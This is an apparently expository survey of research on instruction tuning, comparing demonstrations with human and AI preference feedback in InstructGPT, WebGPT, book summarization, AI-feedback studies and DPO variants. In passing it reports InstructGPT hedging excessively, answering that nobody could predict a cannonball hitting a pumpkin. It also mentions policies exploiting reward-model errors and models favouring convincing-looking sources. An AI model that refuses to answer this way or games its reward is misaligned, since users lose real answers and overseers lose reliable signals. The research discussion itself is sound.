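| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | Demonstrations and preferences | 71% |
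| SFT model | Preferences | 73.4% |

The 85% figure reflects the combined effect of everything OpenAI did to GPT-3, as does the paper's most famous result, that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The comparison with the SFT model comes much closer to isolating the effect of preference learning.

The Bradley-Terry formula offers a rough way to divide the gain between demonstrations and preferences. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points between their scores, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model to a gap of 1.01. On this scale, preferences account for a little under 60% of the improvement over GPT-3, and the earlier demonstrations account for the rest. But the win rates are too inconsistent to take this split literally. The same calculation puts the SFT model slightly behind GPT-3 with worked examples in its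 prompt, although Ouyang and colleagues found the SFT model to be better.

The preference stage didn't help on some measures, such as toxicity. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the SFT model was the least toxic. It was also the least preferred on that test, possibly because it gave very short or broken answers.

The SFT comparison isn't a clean ablation either. The SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while InstructGPT started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. InstructGPT's last training stage also used about 12 times as much computing power as training the SFT baseline.

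A less obvious problem is that the preferences influenced the baselines. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose the final version of the SFT model and, in a contest between two of the researchers, the worked examples for GPT-3's prompt. This probably made the baselines stronger, in which case the comparison understates what the preferences can do.

Every model in the main comparison that was trained on preferences was also trained on demonstrations. The prompts depended on demonstrations too, because most came from customers trying an earlier model that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. No baseline learned from the extra demonstrations that the contractors could have written in the time they spent ranking.

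### WebGPT and choosing among 64 answers

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to research answers on the web. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The engineers built a text-only browser with a short list of commands:

- Search for a phrase with Microsoft's Bing.
- Follow a link.
- Find some text on the page.
- Quote a passage, which the browser saves as a reference.
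- Scroll up or down by one, two or three steps.
- Jump to the top of the page.
- Go back to the previous page.
- Stop browsing and write the answer.
- Stop without answering, because the question is nonsensical or controversial.

These hand-designed commands contributed a good deal to WebGPT's answers. Bing found the relevant pages, and the quote command supplied each answer's sources. The model still had to learn when to use each command, and Nakano and colleagues point out that a pretrained model couldn't have used the browser without training on the command format. They therefore collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and about 16,000 of these were used to train the final reward models.

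The researchers used the reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the cloned model, and for best-of-n selection, which does not train the cloned model any further. In best-of-n selection, the cloned model answers the same question n times, the reward model scores every answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose one in ten of the cloned model's answers is excellent. A batch of 4 will contain at least one excellent answer 34% of the time, and a batch of 64 will contain one 99.9% of the time. If the reward model scores excellent answers highest, selecting from batches of 64 makes a usually mediocre model reliably excellent, though it takes 64 times as much computation per question. But selection can't produce an excellent answer if the cloned model never writes one.

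| 175-billion-parameter system | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Cloned model | 58% |
| Best of 64 answers from the cloned model | Cloned model | 68% |
| Best of 64 answers from the cloned model | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 answers from the cloned model | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Combining reinforcement learning with selection gave little or no benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better, including that the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts and the reward model can then judge what it found.

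Best-of-n separates the effect of preferences from everything else unusually well. With an uninformative reward, it would pick one of the 64 answers at random, which on average is no better than sampling the cloned model once. The cloned model is therefore the control, and the reward model accounts for the win rate of 68% rather than 50%. Demonstrations still contributed to the reward model, because its training began from the cloned model.

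Nakano and colleagues carefully tuned the cloning baseline, using human ratings and the reward model's scores to adjust the length of training and the randomness of the answers. This alone "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning. If they had published the earlier comparison, readers would have credited preferences with an improvement that better-tuned imitation could provide.

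### Summarizing a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a way to supervise work that takes too long to check. Their contractors needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. The version of GPT-3 they used could only process 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for a whole book.

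They solved both problems with a fixed procedure:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for a typical book.
2. The model summarizes each passage in no more than 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarizes those.
4. The program and the model repeat this until one summary covers the whole book, usually after two more rounds.

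The model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same level, as context. At each level, contractors wrote some summaries as demonstrations and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they didn't have to read the book. A single model learned to summarize at every level.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's pretraining data. This precaution was important because the model, when given a Harry Potter book with the characters renamed, still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. GPT-3 could also answer a standard test's questions about older books and films extremely well without seeing any summary.

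On the new books, the largest model trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat the largest cloned model. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. The reinforcement learning models had learned from many more human labels than the cloned models, so the comparison between them was not an equal one.

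Wu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which both methods got the same number of labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter model on passages from the beginnings of books. The hours below are based on their figures of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

| Training data | Labelling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours | About equal to the next row |
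| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours | About equal to the previous row |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours | Clearly better than the previous row |

In the book summaries project, after the first 10,000 demonstrations, another 10,000 comparisons took 300 hours and improved the model more than another 10,000 demonstrations, which took 1,083 hours. InstructGPT lacked this control, and the result is the best evidence for preferences in any of the three projects. It is especially striking because each comparison provides at most one bit, while a written summary may provide thousands.

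The advantage depended on how much the model had already learned. After only 5,000 demonstrations, comparisons were no better per label than further demonstrations, though they were still cheaper to collect. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become more efficient once the model reaches a certain quality. They did not test comparisons without demonstrations, and the experiment covered only the lowest level of the procedure.

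### Oversight by decomposition

The book project was an early attempt at scalable oversight. It used decomposition, which divides a task too big to supervise into parts that people can manage. Engineers designed the division, contractors demonstrated the steps, and preferences refined the model only after that. The cloned models used the same division, so the gap between cloning and reinforcement learning doesn't measure how much the division contributed. The division must have contributed a great deal, since the model could not have read the books without it.

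Some models were trained only on the opening passages of books and on one higher-level task, combining the summaries of those passages. They summarized whole books about as well as models trained at every level. This is encouraging for decomposition because people supervised only a small, easily checked part of the work, and the models extended what they learned to the rest.

Feedback from the higher levels, however, didn't help, and the final model trained at all levels was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including poor tuning and a bug in the code. They also found that contractors agreed less often when the summaries they were working from were incoherent. If this was the cause, it is a serious problem for oversight, because the judges became less reliable on the tasks where they had to trust the model's earlier work.

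Dividing the task also hid some errors from the judges. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A judge at the next level would see that summary without the original text, and would have to reward a new summary for repeating the mistake. Details that matter only in combination, such as those showing a slowly growing resentment, may also be lost because each is too minor to include in the summary of its passage.

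Books are also unusually easy to divide. A program can cut the text by length, and every step is the same kind of task, which any careful reader can demonstrate. To check a report on climate policy, someone would first have to decide which smaller questions to ask. Wu and colleagues describe how a model might learn to do this but didn't try it. Their results support decomposition for tasks that people already know how to divide, but provide little evidence about tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right division.

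### Whether judging is easier than writing

The usual defence of preference learning is that people judge better than they write, so training on comparisons should be able to produce a model that performs better than its demonstrations. Parts of this argument can be tested using the three projects.

Comparisons were quicker to make than demonstrations. In the book project, a comparison took less than a third as long, partly because contractors read each passage once and then made up to three comparisons. The difference was smaller in WebGPT, where a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Contractors had to read two answers and check their claims against the sources. The saving may shrink as answers become harder to check, though two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

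Only WebGPT provides direct evidence of a model surpassing its demonstrators. People preferred the best of 64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argue that human preferences were essential to this, but they acknowledge that a cloned model might also beat its demonstrators by making fewer random mistakes. Best-of-64 beat WebGPT's cloned model 68% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula suggests that the cloned model would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. By the same estimate, the model trained by reinforcement learning would beat them about 45% of the time. Preferences therefore improved both systems, but probably only best-of-64 surpassed the demonstrators.

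WebGPT's figures also allow a rough estimate of what more demonstrations could have achieved. In the time the contractors needed for the 16,000 training comparisons, they could have recorded about 10,700 more demonstrations, making 2.7 times as many in total. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, the extra demonstrations would have produced a model preferred to the original clone about 55% of the time. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning, which is hardly better, and 68% for best-of-64. By this estimate, the advantage of collecting comparisons came largely from best-of-64 selection, which uses much more computing power for each answer.

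Judgments that are easier to make can also be inaccurate. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time in both InstructGPT and WebGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged excessively. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. WebGPT's contractors judged whether an answer's sources supported it, without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick sources that look convincing, and suggest debate between models as a possible remedy.

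The defence is therefore right that comparisons are valuable for a model that already writes decent answers. The book experiment shows this with equal numbers of labels, and best-of-n shows it without changing the model. But all three projects first trained the model on demonstrations from people who could do the task.

### How many demonstrations a model needs

Later work suggests that the number of demonstrations can be quite small. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples made a model competitive with much larger ones. The InstructGPT experiments had already shown that relevance can matter more than quantity. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. The SFT model was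 trained on only about 13,000 prompts, yet contractors preferred the other two models to it less than 30% of the time.

A formula in the survey helps to explain why a few demonstrations can be so useful. SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

r(x, y) = 1 / π(y|x) if y is the demonstrated answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the demonstrated answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would need a thousand attempts on average to produce that answer, and only then could a judge reward it. The formula gives the answer a reward of 1,000, which exactly makes up for its rarity. In practice, SFT trains on the answer directly, so the model doesn't have to produce it first.

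Some developers have nevertheless left out SFT. In January 2025 DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the main version, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand worked examples.

R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can succeed without a separate demonstration stage. But its reward came from rules that checked the answers and their format, so it doesn't show how well learning from preferences would work without demonstrations. Its pretraining data also contained many worked solutions.

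Jiang and colleagues found that studies published between 2023 and 2025 increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning. Some newer methods switch to demonstrations when the model is failing, or use them only for the hardest questions. Others give the model the beginning of an expert's solution and let it work out the rest. With these methods, the model learns from demonstrations throughout training, so comparing it with the starting model can no longer separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the reward.

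## AI feedback from a critic stronger than the demonstrator

The same OpenAI contractors wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT and ranked its answers. Developers of open models later cut costs by giving both jobs to language models. They often used GPT-3.5's answers as demonstrations and GPT-4, a more capable model, to provide the preferences. In the preference stage, the model being trained therefore began learning from comparisons and from GPT-4 at the same time.

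Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, set out to separate these changes. They distinguish three roles that a language model can play:

- The teacher writes the demonstrations.
- The critic supplies the preferences used in training.
- The evaluator judges the finished models.

"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" concludes that nearly all the improvement from AI feedback in the pipelines it reproduced came from using a critic stronger than the teacher that wrote the demonstrations. Its experiments support this conclusion for those pipelines, but other work shows that feedback can help even without a stronger model.

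### How the experiment worked

The instructions came from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers by GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues kept about 46,000 single-turn examples and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same instructions, so they could change only the teacher.

The full pipeline used SFT to train a pretrained model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) using the critic's preferences for the other 90%. The baseline used SFT on the teacher's answers to all the instructions. Having fewer demonstrations hurt the full pipeline little, since in a test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on all the instructions was barely better than SFT on 10% of them.

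Sharma and colleagues computed the final scores with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The evaluator compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of wins. They used the same model and prompt for both the critic and the evaluator. This should favour the full pipeline, which trains on the evaluator's preferences.

The feedback stage also involved imitation in a second way. Developers usually have the critic compare two answers from the model in training, but Sharma and colleagues replaced one of them with the teacher's answer because this gave better results. Whenever the critic preferred the teacher's answer, DPO made the student more likely to write it. The student was therefore trained on the teacher's answers to every instruction, either as demonstrations or in the pairs. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, though, the student was never trained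 on text by GPT-4, only on GPT-4's choices.

### What the feedback added

| Demonstrations | Preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-4 preferences, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

The results for SFT on GPT-4's answers held for every pretrained model in that comparison, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models. Using Claude instead of GPT-4 gave similar results.

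In the original pipelines, GPT-4's preferences raised the scores of models trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But training on GPT-4's answers instead raised scores at least as much, and using both brought little further gain. The preferences and the answers were therefore substitutes, meaning that their interaction was negative. Developers could have got the same improvement more simply by having GPT-4 write the demonstrations.

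The last row of the table is a demanding test for preferences because every pair compared an answer by GPT-4 with one by a much weaker student. GPT-4 probably preferred its own answer most of the time. If so, its labels gave little information beyond which model had written which answer, like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments. Sharma and colleagues also tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, which could matter where the scores were close.

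Surprisingly, using the critic as the evaluator may also have helped imitation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers compare the copies. On average, the judges favoured their own students by 23.6%. A bias of that size would arise if each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%. When the teachers supplied preferences for DPO instead of answers, the bias was 5.2%.

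GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the students that had copied its answers. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because Li and colleagues found almost no bias when they ran the same test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The comparison in which GPT-4 was the teacher for both models is less vulnerable to this bias, since both had learned from its text.

### Why imitation can win

Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's preferences than the other models. To test whether this was because its answers were poor material for comparison, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama on pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on pairs containing Llama's. The table shows the win rates.

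| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Switching to Mistral's answers added 2.6 points for either model, which is about the size of the statistical error. Switching to the Mistral model added 23.5 points with either set of pairs. Pretraining therefore mattered far more than the source of the pairs. But the table has no scores from before the feedback stage, so we can't tell how much of the 23.5 points came from Mistral learning more from feedback and how much was there already.

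Sharma and colleagues also offer an explanation based on a bandit, a simple decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. Theirs has 100 actions, ranked by reward. A strong teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. They compared two ways of improving the student. With SFT, it copies 500,000 of the teacher's actions. With feedback, a critic who knows the true rewards compares 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, and a reward model learns from the results. The new policy is

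π(a) ∝ π_s(a) × exp(r(a) / β),

where π_s(a) is the probability that the original student picks action a, r(a) is the learned reward and β is 0.1.

Suppose the student picks the 45th action 10% of the time and the 80th once in a billion attempts, and the reward model correctly scores the 80th one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the 80th action relative to the 45th by exp(10), or about 22,000, but the new policy still picks the 80th about 4,500 times less often. Even this is optimistic, because the 80th action would almost never appear in a pair, so the reward model would have no good basis for scoring it. In the simulation, feedback improved the student but left it well short of the policy that had copied the teacher. A smaller β would allow bigger changes, but it would also let the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

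The bandit fits some of the language model results better than others. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, no pair contained an answer by GPT-4, so GPT-4's preferences had no answers of that quality to reinforce. But when GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained one of its answers, so a lack of good examples can't explain why feedback added so little. The reason might be that the pairs contained nothing better than GPT-4's answers.

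The argument reverses if the student sometimes picks actions above the 80th percentile. Feedback can then make those rare successes common, whereas a student that copies the teacher stays near the teacher's level. Feedback can also concentrate the student on a few good actions, while SFT may leave it with a wider range of actions, including some bad ones.

### Why the result does not carry over to human feedback

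Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT is also enough when people provide the data. They give the usual argument for preference learning, that people judge answers better than they write them, and add that people may have little incentive to write thousands of good answers. InstructGPT is consistent with this account, since its contractors both wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, and their rankings still helped.

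Unlike a person, a language model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both. The paper's claim is therefore limited to AI feedback, where replacing people with language models in the same recipe may waste money and give worse results. Sharma and colleagues still think AI feedback could work well if the pairs are varied enough and the critic labels them accurately.

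### Weak critics

If a strong critic were the only source of the gains, a weak one should be useless. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) tested OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, as the critic. They trained it on human preferences from part of a dialogue dataset, then used it to label the remaining pairs. A student with 1.3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and a separate, larger reward model scored the student's answers.

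| Labels used to train the student | Agreement with human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | About 2.2 |
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with labels reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |

The small critic's labels were as useful as human ones, but there is little evidence that they were better. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a gap well within the variation between runs.

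OPT-125M's labels differed from human labels on almost 40% of pairs but did little harm, because most of the disagreements involved answers of similar quality. The larger reward model agreed with OPT-125M in 44.3% of the disagreements. Random errors do more damage because they also reverse the labels on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

This result doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues. OPT-125M was trained on human preferences, so its feedback was a cheaper way to pass on human judgement, and it didn't have to write answers because the dataset supplied them. Before applying DPO, Tao and Li also trained the student to copy the answers that OPT-125M ranked higher. Without that SFT stage, the score fell from 4.84 to 3.83. They report no student trained by SFT alone, so the table doesn't show how much the comparisons added to imitation.

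GPT-4 did worse than OPT-125M as a critic for this student. GPT-4 relied only on a prompt, while OPT-125M had been trained on thousands of human preferences from the same dataset. A critic's general ability may therefore matter less than how well it predicts the judges' preferences.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) provide a better counterexample in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time when the critic was a much larger PaLM 2, and 68% of the time when the critic was the same size as the student. But Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, and people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the larger critic to the users' summaries 79% of the time. Even the small critic may have favored better summaries than the demonstrators wrote.

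Their test on helpful dialogue avoids this problem. The critic was a copy of the student from before reinforcement learning, and it scored each new answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained student to the original 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so the gain must have come from turning the model's judgements into a reward, helped by the researchers' instructions on how to judge. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, treats this kind of self-judging as a way to bring a model's answers into line with its own evaluations.

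### Later tests with matched sources

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the advice to compare AI feedback with equally good demonstrations, but not a general rule that feedback adds nothing beyond such demonstrations.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides a close test, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as both teacher and critic. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. In the feedback conditions, the student wrote both answers in each pair, so the pairs contained none of the larger model's text. The plain critic gave each answer an overall score. The checklist critic scored each answer on a list of requirements for that instruction, with help from small programs that checked things such as word counts. The table shows results on five benchmarks, where higher is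 better.

| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO with the plain critic | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO with the checklist critic | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Ordinary AI feedback did not improve the student on any of the five benchmarks, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' scepticism. But imitation lowered four of the five scores. It raised only the AlpacaEval score, and that gain became a loss after correcting for answer length. Sharma and colleagues had used only AlpacaEval, without this correction.

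Checklist feedback improved every score, so a critic can add something that its own demonstrations do not. Some of the improvement came from the engineering, including the checking programs and a requirement that the researchers wrote themselves and added to every checklist. The student's earlier training also limits the comparison, because Sharma and colleagues started from pretrained models that still had to learn to follow instructions.

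In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did start from pretrained models. In more than 1,000 training runs, they divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. For each task, both kinds of data came from the same type of source, either people or language models. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, using most of the examples for preference training usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

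The case for preference data was weaker only in school mathematics, where GPT-4o annotated both the preferences and the demonstrations. Even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT, much as Sharma and colleagues would predict. The annotation costs were evidence against their view, however, because each comparison cost $0.0011 and each demonstration cost $0.0023.

Two papers show how much the outcome can vary. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that adding preference pairs after SFT improved results slightly, but not statistically significantly. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compared SFT and DPO using the same correct teacher answers to mathematics problems, with incorrect answers added for DPO. DPO matched or beat SFT for most student models. It failed for a small Gemma model that had been very unlikely to produce the teacher's answers itself, but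 starting with SFT fixed the problem. The labels came from checking the answers, so the experiment tests the value of contrasting good and bad answers without depending on a critic's preferences.

Using the critic as the teacher doesn't guarantee the best demonstrations either. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) compared 20 teachers across five pretrained models and found that larger, stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an extreme case from a related method, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them word by word. The most capable of the four teachers was the least effective because its way of answering differed too much from the student's. SFT on the critic's answers can therefore understate what imitation could achieve, and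 a fair baseline may need demonstrations from several teachers.

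## The imitation part of direct preference optimization

Most of the AI feedback experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO). Half of every DPO update pushes the model to copy the better answer in a pair. If a stronger model wrote that answer, the model being trained can pick up some of the stronger model's ability, so even when a method trains only on preference pairs, much of its success may come from imitation. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much imitation contributes.

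### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the drift-penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues had used. The policy that maximizes it is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where ρ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

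r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two scores. Call the chosen answer w and the rejected one l. The gap is then

m = β log(π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)),

and the loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice.

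The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). Since the starting model stays fixed, only the two log π terms in m change during training. Each training step therefore moves the model in the direction

β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)].

The first term in the brackets is the update SFT would make on the chosen answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The weight σ(−m) is large when the model's own scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one, and small when they rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

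Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, π and ρ are the same, so m is 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The chosen answer gets 0.05 times the push it would get in SFT, and the rejected answer gets an equal push down. If training then makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, their ratio grows by a factor of 100. The gap m rises to 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46, so the weight falls to 0.39 and the loss to 0.49.

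The chosen answers can also influence the model before DPO begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from an SFT model, and when none is available, they make one by training on the chosen answers.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so DPO is not simply SFT with a penalty added. In the example, the loss would also be 0.49 if the chosen answer became a tenth as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely. In practice, the chosen answer often does become less likely. The two answers usually have a lot in common, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the chosen one, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

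*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a related problem with the special formatting tokens that appear in both answers. Including these tokens in the loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta's developers suspected that DPO was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once, so they left those tokens out of the loss.

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model even as both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. The paper still adds a term to counteract the fall, as many others do.

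### Adding an explicit imitation term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested such a term on reasoning problems. Their loss for each pair is

DPO loss − (α / |w|) log π(w|x),

where |w| is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and α is 1. Like the margin term in the Atari experiments, the added term rewards copying throughout training. It looks small: for an answer of 200 tokens, it adds a push of 1/200, or 0.005, compared with DPO's initial push of 0.05. But no downward push offsets it, and it doesn't fade as the gap grows.

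The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, so the preferences came from an answer key. To ensure that every problem had at least one correct solution, they also included the dataset's human-written one. They repeated the experiment on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH), but did not report adding human solutions there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one round of training.

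| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, SFT added 9.6 points, DPO added 6.2 and the combined loss added 17.5. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by only 1.7 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MATH and zero on ARC-Challenge, so the two contributions are nearly additive. Imitation could produce most of the gain on MATH, where plain DPO did not help, while DPO produced most of the gain on ARC-Challenge. Even the plain DPO results include some imitation, because half of the DPO gradient raises the probability of the preferred response.

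The fourth row shows that imitating first and then switching to DPO worked less well than doing both together. On MATH, the model scored lower after DPO than it had before SFT. A possible reason is that, in plots from the GSM8K runs, the probability of the chosen answers fell under plain DPO, especially after SFT, but rose when the loss included the imitation term.

SFT alone also made the rejected solutions more likely, almost as much as the chosen ones, presumably because both are written in much the same way. The contrast between chosen and rejected solutions teaches the model to avoid the wrong ones.

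Pang and colleagues caution that the imitation term may be unnecessary when the answers come from other models, but developers have used it widely. Llama 3's developers gave it a coefficient of 0.2 to preserve formatting and keep the model likely to produce the chosen answers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the combined loss also beat plain DPO at training a model to consider several people's perspectives.

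Llama 3's training mixed demonstrations and preferences in both directions. Annotators sometimes edited the answer they had chosen, and the edited version ranked above the original, so some of the preference data contained new demonstrations. A reward model trained on preferences also picked the best of 10 to 30 answers for use in SFT. Comparing Llama 3 before and after DPO would therefore not separate the effect of demonstrations from that of preferences.

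### Methods that learn from both at once

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, made imitation the main part of the loss. Their method needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a copy of the starting model. It minimizes

SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ log σ(log(odds(w) / odds(l))),

where odds(y) = P / (1 − P) and P is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean). Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1, a value the researchers used. The SFT loss pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of 1. The second term adds 0.08 to that and pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of 0.07. In DPO the two pushes are equal, but here the upward one is about 16 times as strong.

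Even this light penalty made a clear difference. In tests with three small models and two datasets, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than those from SFT on the chosen answers 69% to 84% of the time. ORPO's answers scored higher than those from SFT followed by DPO 42% to 71% of the time, and ORPO did best with the largest model. The reward model had been trained on the same preference datasets, which probably favoured the methods that also learned from the rejected answers. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that ORPO's second term also rewards copying the chosen answer, so the separate SFT loss may be redundant.

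Other methods combine the data in the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, look for the reward that maximizes

v × (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the preferences),

where the policy must always be the best one for the current reward. Setting v to zero gives the usual procedure of fitting a reward model to preferences and then optimizing it. They report the largest advantages when one kind of data is scarce or poor. Since the demonstrations and preferences shape the same reward, there is no earlier stage to use as a baseline, and researchers have to retrain without one of them to measure its effect.

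A loss that compares two answers doesn't require preference data. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learned a reward by contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers, and raised a model's average on a public leaderboard from 59.47% to 61.03%. The training looks much like preference learning, but the gain came from using demonstrations differently.

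### How much depends on the chosen answers

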